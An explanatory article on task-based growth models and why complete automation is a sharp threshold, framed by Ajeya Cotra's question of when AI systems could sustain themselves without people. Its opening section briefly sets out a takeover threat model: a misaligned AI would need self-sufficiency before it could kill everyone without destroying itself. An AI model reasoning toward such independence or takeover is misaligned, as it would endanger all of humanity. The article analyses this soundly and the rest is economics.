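# Complete automation as a threshold in task-based growth models, and as an analogy for an AI that no longer needs people

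## Tasks, machines and the meaning of complete automation

In task-based growth models, a country's output comes from many separate tasks, each done by either people or machines. Economists use these models to study automation, in which machines take over tasks from people. In several of them, an economy where machines do 99% of the tasks can have an entirely different long-run future from one where machines do all of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, compare a case where people keep 5% of the tasks for ever with a case where machines eventually take every task. If people keep their 5%, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they get better at those tasks. If machines take every task, growth explodes.

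AI systems today depend on people to mine ores, run chip factories and repair power lines. In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, asked when that dependence might end. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would need to be self-sufficient in this sense before it could kill everyone without also destroying itself. If the last human tasks matter as much here as they do in the growth models, AI's dependence on people could stay close to total for a long time and then end abruptly. Cotra expects a less clear-cut transition, with a period in which nobody can tell how replaceable the few remaining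 workers are.

### Output, capital and labour

A production function is a rule that gives the amount of output for any amounts of inputs. In a bakery, the ovens, mixers and building are capital (K), and the hours the bakers work are labour (L). The recipes and methods make up the technology level (A). If the bakers find a better way to arrange the kitchen, the same ovens and hours yield more loaves. Economists write the rule as Y = A × F(K, L), where Y is output. When they apply it to a whole country, Y is everything the country produces in a year.

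Capital grows through saving. The investment rate (s) is the fraction of output that people put into new machines and buildings instead of consuming it. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, owns 250 units of capital and invests 20% of its output. It adds 20 units of capital over the year. If 5% of the old capital wears out, it loses 12.5 units, so its stock rises by 7.5 units, or 3%. (Jones and Tonetti use the same investment and wear rates in their simulations.) Saving does not add workers in these models, because the population is either fixed or grows at a rate of its own. Complete automation has a special place in the theory because production then depends only on capital, which saving can increase.

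The capital share is the fraction of income from production that goes to the owners of machines, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to workers. According to Jones and Tonetti, these shares averaged 35% and 65% in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023.

### Tasks and the automated share

A task is one step in production that either people or machines can carry out, such as threshing grain or welding a car door. The automated share (β) is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Complete automation means β = 1, so no task needs human labour. The economist Joseph Zeira began this line of modelling in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) keeps his assumption that one unit of labour produces one unit of any task not yet automated, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any automated task.

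In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and finishes two units of a task per hour, while a machine costs $60 an hour and finishes twelve. Each unit costs $10 with the worker and $5 with the machine, so the firm uses the machine. If the machine finished only four units an hour, the firm would keep the worker, even though the machine could do the task. In this version, β therefore measures what machines actually do, and complete automation arrives when machines are cheaper for every task.

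Tasks are also different from jobs. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes the mistake of treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the tasks a machine can do, when the remaining tasks may expand and the nature of the job may change. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them because software would read the scans. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

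Measuring β is hard. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, and estimated that the automated share for US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic", and the figures are best treated as rough estimates.

### The elasticity of substitution

How much the last tasks matter depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures this. When the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, producers raise their use of it by σ% relative to the other.

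When σ is above 1, spending moves towards whatever has become cheaper, as with supermarket checkouts. Staffed and self-service tills do the same work, so if self-service becomes a little cheaper, a shop will shift heavily towards it and could manage with no staffed tills at all.

A farmer for whom σ equals 1 might always spend two thirds of the budget on land and one third on fertiliser. If the price of fertiliser halves, the farmer buys twice as much. More fertiliser lets the farmer grow the same crop on less land, but nothing grows without land.

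When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the tasks are complements, like harvesting wheat and driving it to the mill. A farm with ten times as many lorries and the same harvest delivers hardly any more grain, so when haulage gets cheaper, the farmer buys only slightly more of it and spends less on it overall.

One formula covers all three cases, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES production function. For two equally important tasks, in amounts X₁ and X₂, it is

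Y = A × [½ X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is Y = A × X₁^½ × X₂^½, the Cobb–Douglas form. At σ = 0.5 it simplifies to A divided by (½/X₁ + ½/X₂). The growth models use the same formula with a continuous range of tasks instead of two.

The table below sets A = 1. People do the first task and machines do the second.

| Human task | Machine task | Output, σ = 2 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
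|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 30.25 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

With σ = 2, output rises without limit as machine work increases, and machines produce a lot with no human help. With σ = 1, output still rises without limit, though more slowly, and human work is an essential input, meaning that output is zero without it. With σ = 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in machine work doesn't quite double output, and the next adds almost nothing. The human task is then a weak link, a task that limits total output because the other tasks cannot make up for a shortage of it.

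Most of the evidence suggests that σ is below 1 in real economies. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of published estimates by Gechert and colleagues with a mean of 0.3, and individual studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates measure substitution between capital and labour overall, which is easier than substitution between tasks because firms can also move tasks from people to machines. The estimates are therefore upper limits for σ, and Jones and Tonetti settle on 0.3. They also cite computers as evidence that σ is below 1. A chip today holds some 50 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, that share should have grown as computing became cheap. None of this evidence comes from an economy in which people do only one task in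 a hundred, so applying it there is an extrapolation.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that activities whose productivity hardly improves tend to become increasingly expensive compared with those whose productivity improves quickly. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, occurs whatever the value of σ, because wages in the slow activities have to keep pace with wages in the fast ones. When σ is below 1, the slow activities also take up a growing share of all spending.

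In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers can either make shirts or cut hair, and customers value the two equally, with σ = 0.5. At first a worker produces one shirt or one haircut an hour. Half the workers do each job, and the CES formula with A = 1 gives a combined output of 50. New machinery then makes shirt workers a hundred times as productive, while haircuts take as long as before. The best division of labour now puts 9 workers on shirts and 91 on haircuts, and combined output rises to about 165. Another hundredfold improvement in shirtmaking leaves one worker on shirts and raises output to about 196, and further improvements in shirtmaking can never raise it past 200.

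The barbers are as good at their work as before, but their pay has to keep up with pay in the shirt factory, or they would leave. A haircut that used to cost as much as one shirt therefore now costs as much as 10,000. Customers don't much want to replace haircuts with shirts, so haircuts go from 50% of all spending to 91% and then 99%.

Aghion and colleagues apply this to automation, with the tasks that machines do in place of shirts and the tasks that people do in place of haircuts. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti's historical figures are consistent with this, though their β is rough. In 2023 machines did 81% of the tasks and earned 42% of the income, while people did the other 19% and earned 58%. Similarly, software accounts for about 2% of US output, and Jones calculates that an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about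 2% richer.

### Long-run growth, and output with no people

A claim that something changes abruptly at complete automation can mean two different things. The first is that the long-run growth rate of output jumps when the share of tasks left to people goes from tiny to zero. Jones and Tonetti's comparison of 5% with nothing is of this kind. Long-run growth depends on saving, technical progress and the build-up of capital over decades, so a large eventual difference may not be visible in any particular year along the way.

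Complete automation can also be a claim about whether anything is produced without people. The test is whether output, Y, is zero when labour, L, is set to zero and the machines are those that exist on a given day. Saving and the passage of time don't matter here.

The bottom row of the table is a small version of that exercise, and it shows why the two claims need separate treatment. At σ = 2, machines produce something without people long before automation is complete, but at σ = 1 or below they produce nothing on their own until β reaches 1. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, the long-run growth rate can therefore rise gradually as machines take over more tasks, yet output would fall to zero if the workers disappeared, whether β were 0.5 or 0.99. Jones and Tonetti's model also doesn't count a task towards β if a machine could do it only at a higher cost than a worker. If there were no workers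 left, that machine would be the only way to do the task, and its cost would hardly matter.

Cotra applies the second claim to real industries in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She observes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would cut its output by 100%, and that this has always been true. If nobody could do farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle in the fields. She uses "adequacy" for the first moment at which the loss in some sector is smaller than 100%, so that machines can barely keep going by themselves. Adequacy is separate from how much the machines contribute. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements.

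An industry can therefore be almost entirely automated and still fail this test. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee argued that for many tasks a robot could do 99% of the work and still need a person on site for the rest. If a resource has to come from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra raised the possibility that a few thousand people might be enough to fill such gaps in an AI-run economy, but Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

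## Growth in Zeira's model as the automated share rises

### Why some countries mechanise first

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but need more capital. He found that only countries with high productivity adopt them, and that adoption greatly widens the productivity gap between those countries and the rest.

Whether a machine is worth renting depends on wages. Suppose a threshing machine costs $30 a day to rent and replaces two workers. Where farm workers earn $20 a day, a farmer who rents the machine saves $10. Where they earn $10, the farmer would lose $10, so people keep threshing by hand. Productive countries tend to have higher wages, so they adopt the machines and become more productive still. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, add that workers in the remaining tasks then have more capital to work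 with, which raises their wages and makes the next machine worth adopting.

Aghion and colleagues keep Zeira's tasks but leave out the farmer's decision, so low wages cannot stall automation in their simplified version. They fix β, the automated share, and ask how fast the economy grows in the long run at each value.

### From tasks to a growth rate

The simplified version sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, the Cobb–Douglas case. Imagine a large number of equally important tasks. Machines do a fraction β of them, so each automated task gets K/β units of capital. People do the rest, and each of their tasks gets L/(1−β) units of labour. Output is then

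Y = A × (K/β)^β × (L/(1−β))^(1−β)

The β and 1−β underneath K and L only multiply output by a constant between 1 and 2, which has no effect on growth while β stays put. Without it, the formula is

Y = A × K^β × L^(1−β)

Let g be the growth rate of A. Output per person then grows at g plus β times the growth rate of capital per person. In the long run, capital and output must grow at the same rate. If output grew faster, investment, which is a fixed fraction of output, would become larger and larger compared with the existing capital, and capital would speed up until it caught up. So the growth rate of output per person equals g plus β times itself, which means that it equals

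g/(1−β)

Following a single improvement through the economy gives the same result. Suppose better methods raise output by 1% and β is 0.5. People invest part of the extra output, and capital eventually rises by 1%, which adds another 0.5% to output. That leads to more investment, which adds another 0.25%, and so on, until the total reaches 2%. If β is 0.99, each round is almost as big as the one before and the total is 100%.

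For g = 1%, the long-run rates are:

| Automated share β | Long-run growth per person | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% a year | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 1% |

The growth rate rises continuously and without limit as β approaches 1. At β = 0.999 it is 1,000% a year, and growth reaches every higher rate at some β below 1. At β = 1 the formula divides by zero. Growth then has no steady rate and keeps speeding up for as long as A improves, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I growth explosion.

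### The jump when technology stands still

If A does not grow, long-run growth jumps when β reaches 1. Suppose A stays at 1, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. At any fixed β below 1, whether 0.5 or 0.99, capital builds up until it is worth four years of output. Investment then only replaces the capital that wears out, so growth stops.

At β = 1, labour drops out and output is A × K. Doubling capital doubles output, so investment has no diminishing returns. Economists call this AK growth, and its rate is sA − δ, where s is the investment rate and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. In the example, that is 0.2 × 1 − 0.05, or 15% a year. Long-run growth rises from zero to 15% when machines take over the last task.

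The size of the jump depends on A, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If A is 0.4 instead of 1, growth at complete automation is only 3%. If A is 0.25, growth is zero. Below that, the stock of machines shrinks even though no task needs a person, because machines wear out faster than they are replaced.

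All of this assumes that β stays fixed. In Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2005), β keeps rising. The cost of a machine rises without limit as the task it performs gets harder, and Zeira gives the jobs of chief executive and engineer as examples that are very hard to mechanise. Each rise in wages makes a few more machines worth buying. Some tasks are always left for people, yet growth can continue forever with no other kind of technical progress.

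Growth continues only if the economy's general productivity, divided by the average cost of a machine, is greater than 1 plus the rate at which people discount the future. Each period in the model is long enough for all capital to wear out. If the ratio is 2 and people discount the future by 50% a period, consumption eventually grows by a third each period. If the ratio is 1.4 and the discount rate is the same, mechanisation slows and growth dies out. An economy that stays 99% automated therefore stagnates, but one still moving from 99% towards 99.9% does not.

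### How long the long run takes

An economy can take a very long time to reach these growth rates. The easiest way to see this is to track the capital–output ratio, K/Y, which measures capital in years of output. With a constant population, the formulas above give

yearly change in K/Y = (1−β)s − [g + (1−β)δ] × K/Y

The ratio moves towards a final value, closing a fraction g + (1−β)δ of the remaining gap each year. With g = 1% and δ = 5%, it closes 3.5% of the gap a year at β = 0.5, so the gap halves in 20 years. Halving the gap takes 46 years at β = 0.9 and 66 years at β = 0.99. More automation raises the final growth rate but slows the approach to it.

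Each economy in the next table starts with 250 units of capital, the same as the country in the first section, which produces 100 units a year. The table shows the growth rate of output if β stays constant from then on.

| Years from the start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 7.8% | 15.9% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 9.4% | 37.9% |
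| Long run | 2% | 10% | 100% |

A century after machines take over 99% of the tasks, growth is still less than a sixth of its long-run rate. It takes about 245 years to get halfway.

Convergence is slower still when A is constant, because the speed is then (1−β)δ. At β = 0.99, the capital–output ratio needs almost 1,400 years to close half the gap. Even at β = 0.9, an economy that starts with one unit of capital and one of output per worker keeps growing toward an output per worker of 4⁹, or about 262,000. The long-run formula correctly gives zero growth, but the economy would take far longer than a human lifetime to get there.

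### The conflict with twentieth-century growth

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that in industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over long periods, and workers receive a roughly constant share of income, around two thirds. Economists call these patterns the Kaldor facts. Aghion and colleagues consider them a good description of the United States for most of the twentieth century.

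Automation also continued throughout that century, and in the simplified Zeira model it should have raised both the growth rate and the capital share. Jones and Tonetti estimate that β was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If A had grown by 1% a year, the model's long-run growth rate would have risen from 1.5% to 5.3%, and the labour share would have fallen from 67% to 19%. Workers actually received 58% of income in 2023.

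Slow convergence could explain why growth hasn't risen to 5%, but not the labour share, because in a Cobb–Douglas economy capital's share of income equals β straight away. The estimates of β would have to be very wrong to account for a gap of that size.

Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge this flaw in the 1998 model and mention a second one. The model's Solow residual, the part of growth left over after counting the growth of capital and labour, is zero, whereas in real economies it is positive. The simplified version avoids the second flaw because A can grow, but it keeps the first.

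Economists have tried several ways to fix this problem. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, so β need not rise. Zeira's 2005 paper adds a service that machines never take over, so the labour share holds up in the whole economy even as it falls in industry. Aghion and colleagues make tasks complements, which introduces Baumol's cost disease.

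The Kaldor facts are only approximate. Philip Trammell, an economist who reviewed the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, points out in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023) that the capital share has risen both recently and over the longer run. He counts a rising capital share in a model's favour, so long as it settles well below 100%. In the simplified Zeira model, it rises to 100%.

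### An explosion with people still at work

So far A has grown at a rate fixed from outside. Aghion and colleagues also consider a Cobb–Douglas economy in which A comes from research and machines do some of the research. With different letters from theirs, to keep σ for the elasticity, the two equations are

Y = A^η × K^β × L^(1−β)

yearly change in A = K^(βᵣ) × S^λ × A^φ

Here βᵣ is the automated share of research tasks, S is the constant number of researchers, and λ measures how much extra researchers add. The exponent η measures how strongly better technology raises output. The exponent φ is below 1, and past discoveries make new ones easier if it is positive and harder if it is negative.

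The two equations form a loop. Better technology raises output, part of the output becomes new machines, and some of the machines do research that improves technology again. When A rises by 1%, capital eventually rises by η/(1−β) per cent. When capital rises by 1%, A eventually rises by βᵣ/(1−φ) per cent. The strength of the whole loop is the product:

G = η/(1−β) × βᵣ/(1−φ)

If G is below 1, each trip round the loop adds less than the one before. Trammell and Korinek note that technology's growth rate then keeps falling unless the population grows. If G is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If G is above 1, each trip adds more than the last, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion. For example, an economy that doubled in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10, and so on would fit infinitely many doublings into 80 years.

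Aghion and colleagues give an example in which β, βᵣ and φ are all one half, so G equals 2η. An explosion then happens whenever η is above one half, even though people still do half the work in both factories and laboratories. But φ = ½ is optimistic, and they say the evidence points to lower values, because new ideas seem to be getting harder to find.

For a less generous case, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises technology by about a third of 1%. Suppose that machines and people combine in research as they do in production, and that η is 1. Then G is (βᵣ/3)/(1−β). If machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, G reaches 1 when that share is 75%. G is a third when the share is 50%, and 3 when it is 90%.

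If Jones and Tonetti's 81% figure for production were right, automating 57% of research would be enough to cause explosive growth. But that figure also implies a labour share of 19%, so this result is better evidence against the Cobb–Douglas form than for a coming growth explosion.

The threshold in this model comes before complete automation. As β approaches 1, the first part of G grows without limit, so G must pass 1 at some point as long as machines do some research. Trammell concluded that automating everything in both sectors always produces a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas become harder to find. He thought this could have been the chapter's headline result. He answered the objection that infinite output is physically impossible by pointing out that exponential growth that lasts forever is impossible too. The formulas are useful for working out when growth would speed up, and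 how sharply.

### The mistake in the proof

The published proof of this result contained an error. Aghion and colleagues tried to show that the growth rate of capital multiplied by the growth rate of technology was greater than a rising power of A, but the last line of their argument did not follow from the one before. Trammell found the mistake while reviewing the chapter for The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, and he supplied a correct proof that leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. Aghion and colleagues agreed with all the reviewers' points and now link to Trammell's proof from a marked-up copy of the chapter.

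The Unjournal suggested that somebody independent check the new proof as well. Jones (2026) has since published a different proof in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. He gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025 as a test, and wrote that he wished he had thought of its answer himself in 2017.

This second proof replaces K and A with two new quantities, u = K^(1−β) and w = A^(1−φ). If nothing wears out, the rate at which u increases depends only on w, and the rate at which w increases depends only on u:

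- u increases in proportion to w^(η/(1−φ))
- w increases in proportion to u^(βᵣ/(1−β))

The two exponents multiply to give G. In the example with every share at one half and η = 1, u increases at a rate proportional to w², and w increases at a rate proportional to u, so w eventually increases at least as fast as a constant times w^1.5. A quantity that increases at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1 reaches infinity in a finite time. The power here is greater than 1 exactly when G is. Wear and tear slows the increase in u by an amount proportional to u, but as w grows, the term that raises u becomes far larger, so wear and tear only delays the explosion.

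As in any Cobb–Douglas economy, output would still be zero without workers at any time before it became infinite. The explosion depends on σ being 1. If σ is below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth doesn't explode until machines can do every task.

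## Complementary tasks and the output ceiling that disappears at 100%

In a Cobb–Douglas economy, enough machines can make up for a shortage of human work, but they can't when σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues consider σ below 1 the natural case to study, partly because σ above 1 would oddly imply that researchers aren't essential for research and that saving alone could make growth explode, even without automation.

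### Building the production function

Their model uses the CES formula with a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Machines do the tasks from 0 to β and people do the rest. If X is the amount of a task, output is

Y = A × [average of X^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

As in Zeira's model, each unit of capital or labour makes one unit of a task. Capital is then divided among the automated tasks and labour among the human ones.

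An equal division gives the most output. Suppose σ is 0.5 and two tasks share four machines. If one task gets three machines and the other gets one, the average in the formula comes to 1.5. If each gets two, it comes to 2. Moving a machine from a well-supplied task to a poorly supplied one always helps, because the tasks are complements. Each automated task therefore gets K/β units of capital and each human task gets L/(1−β) units of labour, so output is

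Y = A × [β × (K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β) × (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 both outer and inner exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

Y = A / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

Output is high when both fractions in the brackets are small. More capital shrinks β²/K but does nothing to (1−β)²/L.

### Automation spreads capital and concentrates labour

Aghion and colleagues rearrange the formula to show what automation does to each input. They write output as A × F(B×K, C×L), where F is a CES function that does not contain β, and

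B = (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

When β rises, B falls and C rises. At σ = 0.5, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts B from 4 to 1.2 and increases C from 4 to 100, so each machine counts for less than a third as much as before and each worker counts for 25 times as much.

Surprisingly, automation can make capital less useful. Suppose a farm that already ploughs by machine starts to weed by machine too. The same machines now do both jobs, so each job gets less machine time. The people who used to weed can all pick fruit, so the farm picks much more of it. Doing more kinds of work also makes machines more useful, but when σ is below 1, this gain is smaller than the loss from spreading them over more jobs. When σ is above 1, the gain is larger and automation makes capital more useful.

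Automation raises output only if K/β is greater than L/(1−β), so that each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour. With four units of capital, one of labour and A = 1, output is 3.2 at β = 0.5 and 5 at β = 0.8. At β = 0.8, every task gets five units of either labour or capital. Automating further lowers output to 4.7 at β = 0.9 and 4 at β = 1. A country with few machines produces more if people keep some of the work, even when machines could do all of it.

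US data provide some evidence of this twist. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1950 and 2023, the term that multiplies labour grew by 2.3% a year in the private business sector, while the term that multiplies capital shrank by 1.0% a year. Spreading a given stock of machines over more and more tasks would produce this pattern, whereas it would be strange if machines had become worse for seven decades. In farming and computer manufacturing the capital term grew, which Jones and Tonetti attribute to either rapid improvements in the machines or general productivity gains. Their calculation assumes competitive markets, in which each input's income reflects its contribution to output.

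### The ceiling

Suppose β stays fixed and capital grows without limit. The amount of each automated task, K/β, then also grows without limit. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The capital term disappears and leaves

Y = A × [(1−β) × (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

which simplifies to

**output ceiling = A × L × (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))**

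This equals A × C × L. No amount of capital can raise output above it while people still do a share 1−β of the tasks.

With σ = 0.5 and A = 1, the ceiling on output per worker is 1/(1−β)². It is 100 at β = 0.9, 10,000 at β = 0.99 and 1,000,000 at β = 0.999. At β = 1 there is no ceiling. A worker in an economy with no automation produces 1, so the ceiling is also the largest factor by which automation could multiply output per worker.

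At β = 0.9, output per worker is 50 when there are 81 units of capital per worker. Increasing capital per worker tenfold, to 810 units, raises output per worker to 91, and another tenfold increase, to 8,100 units, raises it only to 99.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the same expression by giving the economy a fixed stock of inputs that can do any task, then supposing that some tasks need so little of it that the whole stock can move to the others. With 10% of tasks left and σ = 0.5, they also get a 100-fold increase. They point out that if this happened within a decade, output would grow by almost 60% a year, even though people were still doing a tenth of the tasks. They warn that the calculation assumes unlimited amounts of automated work. If AI supplied only nine times as much of each automated task as before, output could rise by no more than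 about a factor of ten.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ:

| Automated share β | Ceiling per worker, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 100 | 2,154 |
| 0.99 | 720 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |
| 0.999 | 19,300 | 1 million | 10 billion |

Erdil and Besiroglu think σ would have to be about a third or lower to prevent massive increases in output, and that this is probably below the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti use a lower value, 0.3, because they treat the estimates for capital and labour as upper limits on σ between tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu take them as a direct guide to it. Jones and Tonetti's reading seems better supported because it allows for firms moving tasks from people to machines.

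Jones and Tonetti also get much smaller gains from unlimited automation because they do not move workers between tasks. With σ = 0.3, they find that unlimited machine work in 95% of tasks multiplies output by 3.6, whereas the ceiling formula gives 72. The ceiling is 20 times higher because moving the whole workforce into the remaining 5% of tasks gives each of them 20 times as much labour. A version based on income shares is easier to apply, because nobody can observe β directly. If AI did an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now earns a third of US income, and nothing else changed, output would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5.

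### What changes at exactly 100%

The next table shows economies with σ = 0.5 in which A stays at 1, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. For β below 1, it shows the values once growth has stopped.

| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output ceiling per worker | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| Output per worker when growth stops | 80 | 7,550 | 750,500 | Growth never stops |
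| Long-run growth a year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Yearly output from one more unit of capital | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Workers' share of income | 80% | 75% | 75% | 0% |

These economies settle below their ceilings because their capital stops growing once investment only replaces what wears out. At σ = 0.5, the workers' share of income equals output divided by the ceiling, so it stays at about three quarters however few tasks people have left. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, it would shrink in proportion to the number of tasks they do.

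The contrast is even starker if A improves. For any β below 1, the output ceiling and capital both grow at the same rate as A. As capital per worker rises, the value of an extra unit of capital falls towards zero and the workers' share rises towards 100%. Output per worker then grows at the rate of A alone. At β = 1, an extra unit of capital always adds A units of output, so investment produces AK growth, and the workers' share is zero because there is nothing for them to do.

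In practice, workers could still find jobs at β = 1 if they accepted wages equal to the cost of using a machine. If machines can do every task and firms choose freely between machines and people, output is A × (K + L). A worker then adds as much output as one unit of capital, so the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero as capital grows, instead of falling to zero at once.

The ceiling rises smoothly as β approaches 1, and an economy with little capital may be so far below it that it grows for a long time as if no ceiling existed. But the economy's long-run outcome changes abruptly at β = 1, where the ceiling disappears.

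### When the automated share keeps rising

A fixed β is a strong assumption, and Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can grow forever without reaching 100% automation. Suppose people automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year. The share left to automate shrinks from 10% to 1% to 0.1% but never reaches zero. The workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so C grows at θ/(1−σ) a year, and output grows at the same rate in the long run.

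With σ = 0.5 and θ = 1%, output grows at 2% a year with no improvement in A. Two forces keep the income shares steady in the long run. Automation raises the capital share by giving machines more to do, but the build-up of capital makes automated goods cheaper, which lowers it. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share is

(β/(1−β))² × L/K

With the same investment and depreciation rates as before, the capital share settles at 35%. The growth rate and income shares can therefore stay constant while machines take over more tasks, consistent with the Kaldor facts.

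This result is fragile because it requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. Machines have clearly also improved at tasks they already did, as when farmers replaced early tractors with ones that steer by satellite. If A grows as well, Aghion and colleagues find that the capital share, the growth rate or both generally rise over time. They can produce something closer to US history by alternating 30-year periods of automation with 30-year periods without any, but they chose that pattern to match the history.

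Very fast automation can also stop the ceiling from limiting growth, even if people always have some tasks left. Pascual Restrepo worked out that if the automation rate θ is high enough, the capital share goes to 100% and the model turns into the AK model. In the example, saving can increase capital by at most 15% a year. If people automate more than 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises faster than that, and output never catches up with it. The economy then grows at 15% a year in the long run, just as it does at β = 1. The sharp break at 100% therefore applies to economies where automation stops or slows down.

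### A growth explosion from automating all goods production

Aghion and colleagues' first example of a growth explosion assumes that from some date machines do every task in the production of goods. Output is then A × K, and if A grows at a rate g, the growth rate of output is

g + sA − δ

With A = 1, g = 1%, s = 20% and δ = 5%, output grows at 16% a year. After 70 years A has doubled and growth is 36%. After 139 years A has doubled again and growth is 76%. The growth rate is finite at every date but keeps rising, so this is a Type I explosion.

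The ceiling disappears only if every task is automated. If β stays at 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 10,000 × A × L and grows at only 1% a year. Better technology still raises the value of every machine, but there are too few people for the remaining tasks. Growth may be very fast while output is far below the ceiling, but it eventually falls to 1%.

### A growth explosion from automating all research

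The second example automates research. People make all the goods with the help of technology, so Y = A × L, and they invest part of the output in machines, which do all the research:

yearly change in A = K × A^φ

If φ is above zero, the result is a Type II explosion, even though people still do all the work outside the laboratory.

Because capital comes from output and output depends on A, one can get the basic idea by replacing K with A. The yearly change in A is then proportional to A^(1+φ), so A's growth rate increases as A does. If φ is 0.5 and technology starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 2%, then

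A = 1 / (1 − 0.01 × t)²

where t is the number of years. This is infinite when t is 100.

The full argument has to allow for capital growing at a different rate from technology. Leaving out wear and tear, the growth rate of A is (K/A) × A^φ and the growth rate of K is sL × (A/K). They can't stay equal, because K/A would then be constant, which would keep the growth of K constant while the growth of A sped up. So A eventually grows faster than K. Multiplying the two growth rates gives sL × A^φ. Since the growth of A is the larger of the two, its square must be greater than this product. The growth rate of A is therefore at least proportional to A^(φ/2), which is enough to reach infinity in a finite time. (Jones later added the word "eventually" to this step of the published proof.)

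With σ below 1, a single leftover share of research tasks prevents the explosion. The yearly change in A is then A^φ × F(B×K, C×S), where S is the number of researchers. As capital grows, the researchers become the scarce input, and the equation approaches

yearly change in A = A^φ × C × S

Capital has dropped out of the equation, so extra output no longer speeds up research. If machines do 99% of research tasks and σ is 0.5, each researcher counts as 10,000, but that multiplier doesn't grow. The table compares partial and complete automation for φ = 0.5, with technology initially growing at 2% a year in both cases. It uses the simplified equation for complete automation and assumes that researchers are already the scarce input under partial automation.

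| Year | A, all research tasks automated | A, some research tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 100 | Infinite | 4.0 |

By year 100, the economy that still needs researchers has slowed to 1% growth a year. Continued automation can sustain its growth. If the share of research tasks left to people shrinks by a constant fraction θ each year and the number of researchers stays the same, technology's growth rate settles at θ/((1−σ)(1−φ)). With θ = 1%, σ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, that is a fast but steady 4% a year.

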